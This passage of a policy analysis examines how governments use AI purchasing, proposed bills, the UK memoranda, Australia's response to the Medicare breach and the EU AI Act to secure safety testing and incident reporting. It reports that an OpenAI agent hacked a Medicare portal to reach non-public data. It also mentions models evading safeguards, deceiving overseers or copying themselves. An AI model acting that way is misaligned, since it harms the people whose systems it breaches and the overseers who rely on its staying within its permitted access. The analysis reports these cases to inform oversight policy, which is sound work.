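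The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. With each bid, a covered company would describe how it vets staff, controls access to its models, secures its supply chain and prevents theft of model weights. It would also report known or suspected espionage, theft and sabotage. Vincent adds that the reports would cover cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had prompted. At least every 90 days, the company would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

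Companies would have to report urgent problems without waiting for the next certification. A company would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights, and the secretary would then have seven days to tell the Armed Services committees in Congress. The company would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior in a model within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. These duties are much broader than the GSA clause's 72-hour rule, which covers only incidents that may compromise government data.

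Because S. 5601 sets conditions on the developer, a company could not comply by changing only what it ships to the Pentagon. Reporting is fairly cheap, so most developers would probably accept it to keep even a modest amount of defense business.

But the bill would mainly make companies describe their security. Its guidance on reducing insider threats is voluntary. A company that truthfully reported that 500 employees can copy its weights would have met its duty to report, and the Pentagon would then have to decide whether to buy from it anyway. The bill also depends on what developers choose to look for, since a developer that never tests whether its model evades safeguards will have few such incidents to report.

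Companies write the certification themselves, so it has the usual weaknesses of self-attestation. A company that knowingly makes a false one could face a case under the False Claims Act. The consequences of a late or careless report would probably depend on the secretary's rules. The secretary would need to use those rules to reassure developers that an honest report will not be used to exclude them. Developers have reason to fear such exclusion after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

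The sponsors are mostly worried about spies. In an October letter described in IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, Banks warned that a malicious employee could steal model weights or plant a back door in a system the military uses. He cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage. Better protection against spies would also benefit the public, because a stolen model can be misused against anyone, but it would not stop a customer from using the commercial version to plan an attack.

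Members of the House have proposed both weaker and stricter conditions. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a change to the annual defense bill proposed by Ronny Jackson of Texas, also addresses insider threats. It would direct the Pentagon to issue guidance but states that no contractor has to adopt any of it. An amendment by Janelle Bynum of Oregon (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would prohibit the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending an AI contract unless the contractor files a "functional bill of materials" for its AI. This would set a true pass/fail minimum, but a company could meet it by filing a document.

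The reach of a House draft on AI incident reporting depends on what counts as an incident and who must report it. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft covers any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, or operates outside approved guardrails. But the draft does not make clear who would have to report. If only military units had to, the program would collect reports of failures in the Pentagon's own systems and might miss the same model's failures elsewhere.

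### Approval before a contract

In a May 2026 letter to President Trump, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed a much tougher condition. To qualify for federal contracts, a developer would have to complete a government evaluation of its model before release and receive "a greenlight for release."

The proposed rule would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. It would count affiliated companies together so that a developer could not avoid the rule by splitting itself up. The rule would be defined by developer because a model's abilities also depend on the software around it and on how much computing power it uses when it runs. A threshold based on the model alone could therefore soon be out of date.

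The evaluations would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The letter suggests adding other dangers later, including models that deceive their overseers, copy themselves or automate AI research. The proposed range is wider than the cyber benchmark in the June 2026 executive order.

Under the proposal, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would develop the testing methods and give technical advice, perhaps with help from the national laboratories. But the letter does not say which official would approve a model or how dangerous a model would have to be to fail. A developer needs to know both before it can judge what meeting the condition would require. A developer can prepare for a rule that a model may not help a novice make a known pathogen, but the meaning of "acceptable national security risk" might change after each election.

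A developer whose model failed safety testing would lose federal business but could still release the model, unless the government stopped it by other means. This makes the proposal easier to adopt than licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), which argued for voluntary vetting, questioned what legal authority the president would have to force developers to submit their models.

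The condition would also be weaker than licensing, because a developer could decide that releasing the model was worth more than its government sales. At the earlier estimate of about $18.5 million in lost sales a day, a refusal that delayed a release by 60 days could cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion, more than twice what it had expected from all its public-sector customers in 2026. The group seems to recognize this, since it also asked for mandatory reports under the Defense Production Act and for Congress to create an enforcement office that could impose civil penalties.

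If every leading model failed, agencies would be under great pressure to grant exceptions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, addressed this problem in earlier recommendations on federal AI purchasing. *FLI Response to OMB* argued that agencies should have to submit detailed evidence for a waiver, that the waiver should expire, and that the agency should start looking for a compliant replacement at once. It also recommended that agencies favor bids that did well at reducing the risks of a particular use. Scoring bids this way avoids the problem of every model failing, because the agency can still buy the safest one available.

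### Conditions that governments have already adopted

Congress has already passed one strict purchase condition on AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Pentagon may not use or acquire AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its backer High Flyer or certain countries. A bill introduced in October would extend this approach to the rest of the government. It would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and block purchases of software that relies on them.

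Such bans are simple to write, and officials can usually check compliance by asking where a model came from. But a banned developer cannot regain eligibility by testing its models better, and the bans require no testing from American developers. The bans show that Congress will use purchasing to exclude AI suppliers on security grounds, which is some encouragement for advocates of safety conditions. However, excluding a foreign competitor is much easier politically than restricting a domestic company.

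California's governor also turned to purchasing in the March 2026 order. The state can set conditions on its own contracts without waiting for the federal government, and it can keep them if a president drops the federal ones. However, it would probably have to rely on others' tests for dangerous capabilities, because much of the relevant information about threats is classified.

### Purchasing compared with regulation

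Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, have made the most careful comparison of purchasing with the alternatives, though only for security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US programs that make companies follow security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts from government and industry. They then designed three programs for AI and compared them with self-regulation:

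| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments about programs that do not exist, so readers can use them to rank the options but not to estimate how much safer each one would be.

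Purchasing requirements are less binding than a law because a developer can avoid them by giving up federal business. More developers may do this if the requirements are too strict. The researchers expect a purchasing program to be faster to set up than a law, since it can use existing acquisition rules, and less of a burden on companies that do not sell to the government.

Under one proposal, the Office of Management and Budget would issue a policy, officials would write it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and a new branch of FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, would run it. A developer would choose an accredited outside assessor, submit a security plan and receive an authorization that might last two years. It would have to report incidents and be reassessed after a major model update. If the developer failed to fix a problem, the government could suspend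 or revoke the authorization and warn other agencies.

The required level of security would depend on how the government uses the model. The researchers use a five-level scale from earlier RAND work on protecting model weights. The fifth level is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. Models that handle personnel or financial records would need level one, two or three, depending on the case, and those that handle Secret or Top Secret data would need level five. If no developer could reach level five, the Pentagon would have to waive the rule or stop using frontier models for its most sensitive work.

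Mitch and colleagues point out that developers can currently sell to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of security controls to the computers they use to develop their models. A FedRAMP branch that assessed the developer itself would cover those computers.

The researchers' proposal relied partly on OMB extending its rules on secure software, which OMB has since rescinded. OMB could still write a new policy, but its recent decisions give little reason to expect one that relies on outside assessors.

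A law would also allow much larger penalties. In the researchers' legal program, fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the problem continued, up to a cap such as 2% of annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, so its cap would be $700 million. As a company's private business grows, this cap rises, while the threat of losing federal contracts matters less. The regulator could also halt training.

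The researchers think a purchasing program makes sense for protecting the models the government uses. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that could start with any developer's model, they think strict government standards may be justified, and only their legal program would cover every high-risk developer.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would regulate developers directly. Its definitions, rulemaking powers and framework duties contain no purchase condition and apply whether or not a company sells to the government.

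A developer would be covered if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish and follow a safety framework, its own written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It would also have to pay for an independent audit every year.

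An outside organization licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether precautions were adequate at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The organization could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That risk would give it a reason to be strict, which it might otherwise lack if it hoped to keep the developer as a client.

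The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What they must do | Who checks | Consequences of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5601 | Large Pentagon AI contractors that spent $1 billion on research and development or use such a company's model | Report on security and incidents | The Pentagon, using companies' certified reports | Possible False Claims Act case for a false report; others depend on the rules |
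| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Developers with $100 million in yearly training costs or $500 million in AI revenue | Complete an evaluation and get approval | CAISI advises; the decision-maker is unsettled | No federal contracts |
| Mitch and colleagues' purchasing program | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Meet a security level | Outside assessors and FedRAMP | Loss of authorization |
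| FRONTIER Act | Developers that spent $1 billion on AI in three years, with the revenue and computing tests above | Publish and follow a framework | Auditors, plus licensed assessors for the largest | Include corrective action |

If the FRONTIER Act became law, agencies could use its audits when comparing bids. They might, for example, give points to a developer whose latest assessment found no serious weakness. The government would then not need a separate testing program for its purchases.

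The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government," so an assessor would not have to consider what might happen if the military used a model lawfully but unwisely. The Pentagon would have to address that risk in its own rules and contracts.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Advocates of using purchasing power can fairly say that an agency could write a safety-testing condition into its contracts while Congress is still debating.

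### When a developer only has to have a safety framework

An agency in a hurry might require only that bidders have a safety framework. All the largest developers could meet this condition immediately, and the agency would not have to write technical standards, but each supplier would be free to set its own.

In 2025, Sam Coggins and colleagues analyzed the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to see which actions it required and which it merely encouraged or allowed. They concluded that it did not guarantee any particular practice for reducing risk. It called for tests of only a small minority of the dangers on a broad list of AI risks, and it allowed OpenAI's chief executive to release a model with very dangerous capabilities.

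The complaint about coverage is the weaker of the two. The list the researchers used includes many harms, such as unfair discrimination, that OpenAI's framework was not meant to address. An agency could also name the dangers it cares about in its contract. The chief executive's discretion is a bigger problem, because a company can follow its framework fully and still release a model that failed the company's own tests. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI could also relax its requirements, subject to some conditions, if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

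A stricter later version would answer this criticism only while the company kept it in place. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading companies have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. The group is campaigning for federal rules, so it has an interest in stressing such retreats. But even if its account is partly wrong, a standard that the supplier can rewrite is a problem for the buyer.

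Suppose a developer's framework says it will not release a model that could help make a biological weapon unless its safeguards are "sufficient," and its chief executive has the final say. If the company's tests then show that a new model could help make such a weapon, the wording of the contract determines what the developer may still do.

| The contract requires the developer to | The developer could still release the model by |
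|---|---|
| Have a safety framework | Ignoring the framework |
| Follow its current framework | Changing the framework first, or declaring the safeguards sufficient |
| Follow the framework as it stood when the contract was signed | Declaring the safeguards sufficient |
| Satisfy an outside assessor against a published minimum | Persuading the assessor, or giving up the contract |

Fixing the version of the framework at signing prevents the developer from weakening it during the contract. It can also lock in tests that soon go out of date, so the contract should allow changes that make the framework stricter. Removing the chief executive's discretion is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as "sufficient."

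*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a regulator set minimum standards for public frameworks and never lower them below a level already reached. This rule would stop developers from weakening their safeguards together, but it could also keep a requirement in place after it proved useless. An agency could do the same in a contract by requiring each new model to meet at least the standard the last one met, unless an independent assessor agreed that a test was no longer useful.

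The FRONTIER Act would only partly solve the problem. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, but the provisions those requirements must cover mostly have developers explain how they set thresholds, test their models and decide whether to release them. The annual audit would check whether a developer followed its own framework. A developer could weaken its framework and would then have 30 days to publish its reasons.

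For the largest companies, the licensed assessor also has to consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an outside standard, but it could allow a lot of danger. If a model would produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. A government buyer might reasonably want a stricter rule, particularly since the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

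### Testers, delay and small companies

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026 and described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency has the clearances, but being legally required to review every such model would greatly increase its workload.

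The number of reviews may still be manageable. If six developers each released five models a year and every review took 30 days, the testers would have about two and a half reviews under way at a time. Reviewing major updates as well might double that. Mitch and colleagues also note that having so few frontier developers would allow closer and more individual oversight than is possible in industries with thousands of companies. It may be harder to find people who can judge a model's ability to help with both biological weapons and cyberattacks and are willing to work for a government salary.

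Clearances matter less for some tests than for others. An outside laboratory needs no classified information to check whether a model follows instructions to attack an ordinary company's network. Officials could run the tests that rely on classified information themselves and leave the rest to accredited outsiders. Dividing the work this way would also make it harder for one agency to hide a mistake.

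Developers are likely to object mainly to delay. Gottheimer's bill would give the government 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and would allow the developer to release the model if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also means a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed office ran out of time to review it.

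Under a purchase condition, unlike a licensing law, the developer could release its model on schedule while the agency waited for the test results before buying it. The developer would lose a few weeks of government sales but no private ones, so it would be much more likely to accept this compromise. This would protect the agency but not the public, who could use the model before the results were known.

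A review that controls access to contracts can also be used to punish a company. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that reviewers step aside when their part of the government is in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action with the developer. Read broadly, this rule would now bar the National Security Agency's staff from reviewing Anthropic's models, because the agency belongs to the Defense Department, which is fighting Anthropic in court. The group also wanted the government to publish its methods and findings, except where they would reveal trade secrets or create a danger, and to let Congress's auditors inspect the review system.

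Both main purchasing proposals are meant to spare small companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt any developer below its two thresholds, and S. 5601 would exempt companies with less than $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. A small firm that builds on a covered model could use the review the developer had already passed, unless the firm changed the model in a way that made the results irrelevant.

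Spending thresholds can miss dangerous models, however. A company might adapt an open model for a few million dollars and remove its safeguards, or find a cheaper way to train a capable one. To catch such models without burdening startups unnecessarily, an agency could require a short, free government test for any model intended for sensitive work, and a full review only for those that did well on dangerous tasks.

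## Agreements between governments and AI developers in the UK, the EU and allied countries

Governments outside the United States spend much less on frontier AI than the US government does, yet several have persuaded developers to cooperate on safety. If developers cooperated mainly to protect government sales, these smaller customers should have obtained far less cooperation than the US government has.

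### The British memoranda of understanding

Since February 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has signed memoranda of understanding (written statements of intent) with several AI companies. Most cover both AI in public services and research on safety or security. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore AI tools that help people find government information online. They also agreed to continue Anthropic's research with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

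OpenAI signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) in July 2025. Under it, the two sides "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks. The collaboration "may include" specific projects, such as a new program for sharing technical information, but OpenAI could comply with the text without doing any of them.

Google DeepMind made the firmest promise. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models." The memorandum doesn't define "priority" or specify whether testers get a model before its release or can test it without its filters. Access one day before the public would count as priority but leave testers little time to find problems.

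The series has since extended beyond the small group of frontier developers to companies such as ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices (DSIT, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities*, 2026).

| Company and date | Safety or security term | Prospect of public-sector work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with UK AISI on capabilities and risks | Tools to help people use government services |
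| OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible exchange of technical information | Possible uses in justice, defense and education |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority access for UK AISI and joint research | A possible "Gemini for Government" offer |
| ElevenLabs, June 2026 | Studies of whether people can detect AI voices | More accessible and multilingual services |

All four memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, so ministers could complain but not sue if Google stopped giving UK AISI access.

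The memoranda also separate safety cooperation from purchasing. Google's participation "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for public contracts. This protects its rivals from favoritism, but it also prevents officials from rewarding Google in a tender for having signed. A British agency could still require testing access from every bidder for a particular contract. The memoranda neither require nor prohibit such a condition.

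In practice, the memorandum and government purchasing may be harder to separate. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the main government website, and Anthropic describes this work as building on its memorandum. That does not show that DSIT chose Anthropic because of the memorandum, but a company that has spent months discussing public services with a department's officials will have a good idea of what they want to buy. Any such advantage would come from those discussions, though, and a company could have them without letting anyone test its models.

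Britain also wants investment from these companies, apart from any safety commitments. OpenAI's memorandum mentions a possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centers. DSIT (2025) credits a technology pact with the United States with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in British technology in November 2025 alone. A government that hopes to attract that much investment will hesitate to threaten the companies that might provide it.

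### Testing by UK AISI

In April 2026, UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The testers had access to Anthropic's Mythos model when most people could not use it. They found that it could sometimes carry out a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish. The simulation had no defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected networks.

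Because UK AISI published its findings, a bank or hospital that had never seen the model could learn that it needed to fix its own security flaws more urgently. The American framework for testing frontier models is secret, so outsiders do not get this benefit from it. But UK AISI cannot block a release, and developers do not have to fix the problems the institute's testers find.

Some of the cooperation is research rather than testing. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) describe Google DeepMind's expanded partnership as focused on "foundational security and safety research." A joint study of how to monitor AI models could help every developer, but it would not show whether the next version of Gemini is dangerous.

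### American agreements without a purchase condition

The US government has a much larger budget and has shown it will use export controls and exclusion against a developer. Even so, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, gets access through voluntary agreements similar to Britain's. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, cover evaluations before and after release.

Tillipman notes that by May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined, officials had renegotiated both agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. Voluntary agreements are easy to update, but this also makes it easy for a new administration to redirect the testing toward its own priorities.

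On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. These promises go further than anything in the British memoranda because they concern how a developer runs its whole business, but they are voluntary and nobody can enforce them in court. An agency could give companies some reason to keep them by asking bidders for the auditor's latest report, as long as the auditor had examined safety testing as well as whether the company had the right committees.

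The US and UK have therefore obtained similar kinds of promises despite the difference in their budgets. This suggests that purchasing power is not the main reason developers let governments test their models. But the comparison is rough, because most access terms are not public. American testers may get models earlier, or with fewer safeguards, than British testers do.

### Why developers give access without being paid

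Testing access costs a developer little. In an invented example, supporting a government evaluation takes $2 million of staff time and computing and does not delay the release. If there is a 10% chance that the testers find a flaw that would have cost the company $20 million after release, the expected saving covers the cost even if the government never buys anything. The Mythos evaluation shows why the help might be valuable. Government testing teams have specialist staff and can draw on intelligence about real attackers that a company cannot get elsewhere.

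Tillipman thinks the American scheme benefits developers by giving them a credential to show buyers and an argument against compulsory testing. These advantages could apply in other countries too.

The hope of winning government contracts is probably also a reason developers agree to testing, but it cannot be the only one. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to American testing before they won their Pentagon contracts, and xAI agreed only after it had won its own.

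Developers sometimes support legal duties. *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a report in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, says OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October 2026 that they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their AI agents. OpenAI was under pressure at the time because one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. But a reporting law would also bind competitors, so a company that already reports incidents would no longer look worse than one that doesn't.

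Unpaid cooperation is least reliable when a developer has a lot to lose from a test. A company racing a competitor to release a model can give testers less time, or keep its filters on, without breaking any of the British memoranda. None of them requires a developer to delay a release because of what UK AISI finds.

### Similar agreements in Australia, Canada and Japan

The Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic on April 1. It provides for technical exchanges with Australia's new AI Safety Institute and for exploring how the public service might use AI. It isn't intended to have legal effect, and it gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. Outside safety, Anthropic agrees to follow the government's expectations for data centers in its Australian operations. Those expectations concern the company's local investments more than its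 models.

Canada and Britain signed memoranda with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, at the same time, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. A home government is likely to matter more to Cohere than to OpenAI, as a customer and as a political supporter, so Canada might get more from Cohere in return. But Canada also wants its AI industry to succeed, which gives it a reason not to ask for anything expensive.

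In October 2025, Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute on how to evaluate AI. Like Britain, Japan cooperates with Anthropic through a technical institute instead of a purchasing office.

These agreements have little to do with how much each country buys. Australia even advised its agencies in May 2026 that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" against cyberattacks, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. A buyer that can do without a product can refuse bad terms, but it also has less business to offer a developer in exchange for safety commitments.

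### Australia's response to the Medicare incident

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

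OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff there saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts."

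A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of August 12 would have brought the news almost four weeks earlier. But a typical purchase condition might not have applied even if Services Australia had been an OpenAI customer, because the agent was running inside OpenAI and Australia had not bought it. The General Services Administration's 72-hour rule, for example, covers only incidents that affect the model used for the contract. To cover this incident, Australia would have needed a condition covering everything the developer's models did.

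An earlier report would have helped only if the right people had read it. A purchase condition or a law could name an official to receive urgent reports. This would cost little and would have avoided much of the nine-day delay.

As far as its published plans show, the Australian government did not use its purchasing power to respond to the incident. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review. The review's *Terms of Reference* include reporting requirements, the duties of AI companies and the adequacy of existing law, but not the terms on which agencies buy AI. The government also ordered departments to check the security of their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). These checks could prevent a similar break-in, but they impose no requirements on OpenAI.

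On November 10, ministers accepted the review's 18 recommendations and promised new legislation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalize companies for breaking safety duties, failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute. None of the reported measures would change the government's contracts.

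Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said reporting would be mandatory, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review only recommends that officials consider reporting requirements and creates no new duty. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, but an agency could require reporting sooner by including it in its next AI contract.

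According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review suggests exploring protections for developers that disclose incidents or near misses. This would address developers' fear that officials will use an honest report against them, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic probably made worse. Another recommendation could make developers less willing to report, because it asks officials to consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. A company that might face prosecution would want its lawyers to read every report first, unless the law protected what it disclosed.

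The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologized within a week of the government announcing the breach and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks. Australia obtained both through public embarrassment, which costs a government nothing but works only after an incident becomes public.

### EU law and EU purchasing

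The European Union already has the kind of law that Australia is planning. Its AI Act applies to a general-purpose model because the developer offers it in the EU, whether or not any European agency buys it. Since August 2025, developers of models with "systemic risk" have had to

- evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks they could pose across the EU;
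- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- protect the models and the computers they run on against attack.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act proposed in the US Congress.

These duties largely match the purchase conditions that American advocates want, but developers could lose more by breaching them. In August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $35 billion, the maximum would be $1.05 billion, about twice what Anthropic expected to earn from all its public-sector customers in 2026. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it and, in serious cases, restrict its sale.

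The act still leaves developers much discretion. They do most of the testing themselves, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act. This is the main difference from the British memoranda, which place no duties on a company that declines to sign.

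EU purchasing adds fairly little to the AI Act's requirements. In March 2025, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for agencies' AI contracts. One version covers systems the act classes as high-risk, such as those used to decide who gets a public benefit, and a lighter one covers other systems. Agencies don't have to use the clauses, and those that do can change them.

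The clauses cover the system an agency receives, including its risk management, data, records and human oversight. They were not designed to make a frontier developer test its base model for dangerous knowledge or protect its weights. A city with a faulty system can enforce its own contract without waiting for a regulator. The clauses might also matter more for military and national security systems, which the act largely exempts, but a defense ministry would have to write most of the terms itself.

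Sanchez-Graells objects that public buyers cannot write good AI standards. This objection is less serious for frontier models in the EU because the law sets the main standards there, and a buyer can ask a developer for evidence that it meets them.

### Whether allies would gain by buying together

Allied governments could try to increase their leverage by setting the same purchase condition and refusing to buy from any developer that rejects it. The gain would depend on the condition. In the earlier invented example, protecting every copy of a model's weights costs a developer $150 million a year, and it cannot cheaply limit that protection to government customers. If five governments each brought the developer $40 million a year in profit, it would refuse the condition from any one of them acting alone. Together they would bring in $200 million, so it would accept the condition and protect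 every copy.

The group could lose one member and still cover the cost with the remaining $160 million, but if two left, the remaining $120 million would not be enough. Each member would be tempted to leave, because it would benefit from better-protected weights even if it bought from any developer it liked. A government that wanted a new data center might be the first to make an exception.

Allied governments may spend too little with AI developers to secure a condition that is expensive to meet. Anthropic's forecast of more than $500 million in public-sector revenue for 2026 included its American customers, so the allied share must have been lower. A joint condition could probably still secure something inexpensive, such as company-wide incident reporting, but the memoranda suggest that developers will often agree to inexpensive measures anyway. Joint buying could add a binding promise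 with a deadline.

Governments could also make a condition cheaper for developers to meet by accepting one another's tests. If each evaluation cost $2 million, satisfying five governments separately would cost a developer $10 million, while a single evaluation accepted by all five would cost $2 million. Some technical cooperation is already under way. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement under which Australia's and Britain's institutes share information and testing practices. DSIT says UK AISI also works with other countries' institutes through an international network. Sharing methods would make it easier for countries to accept one another's results, but does not commit them to do so.

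The United States would be the most valuable member of a buying group and perhaps the hardest to recruit. The Pentagon has asked for fewer limits on the models it uses. Under the General Services Administration's clause, a developer that changed a model to meet a strict allied condition might also have to disclose the change to the US government, its largest government customer. Britain, Australia and the others could act without the United States, but they would be asking mostly American companies to put a smaller group of customers first.
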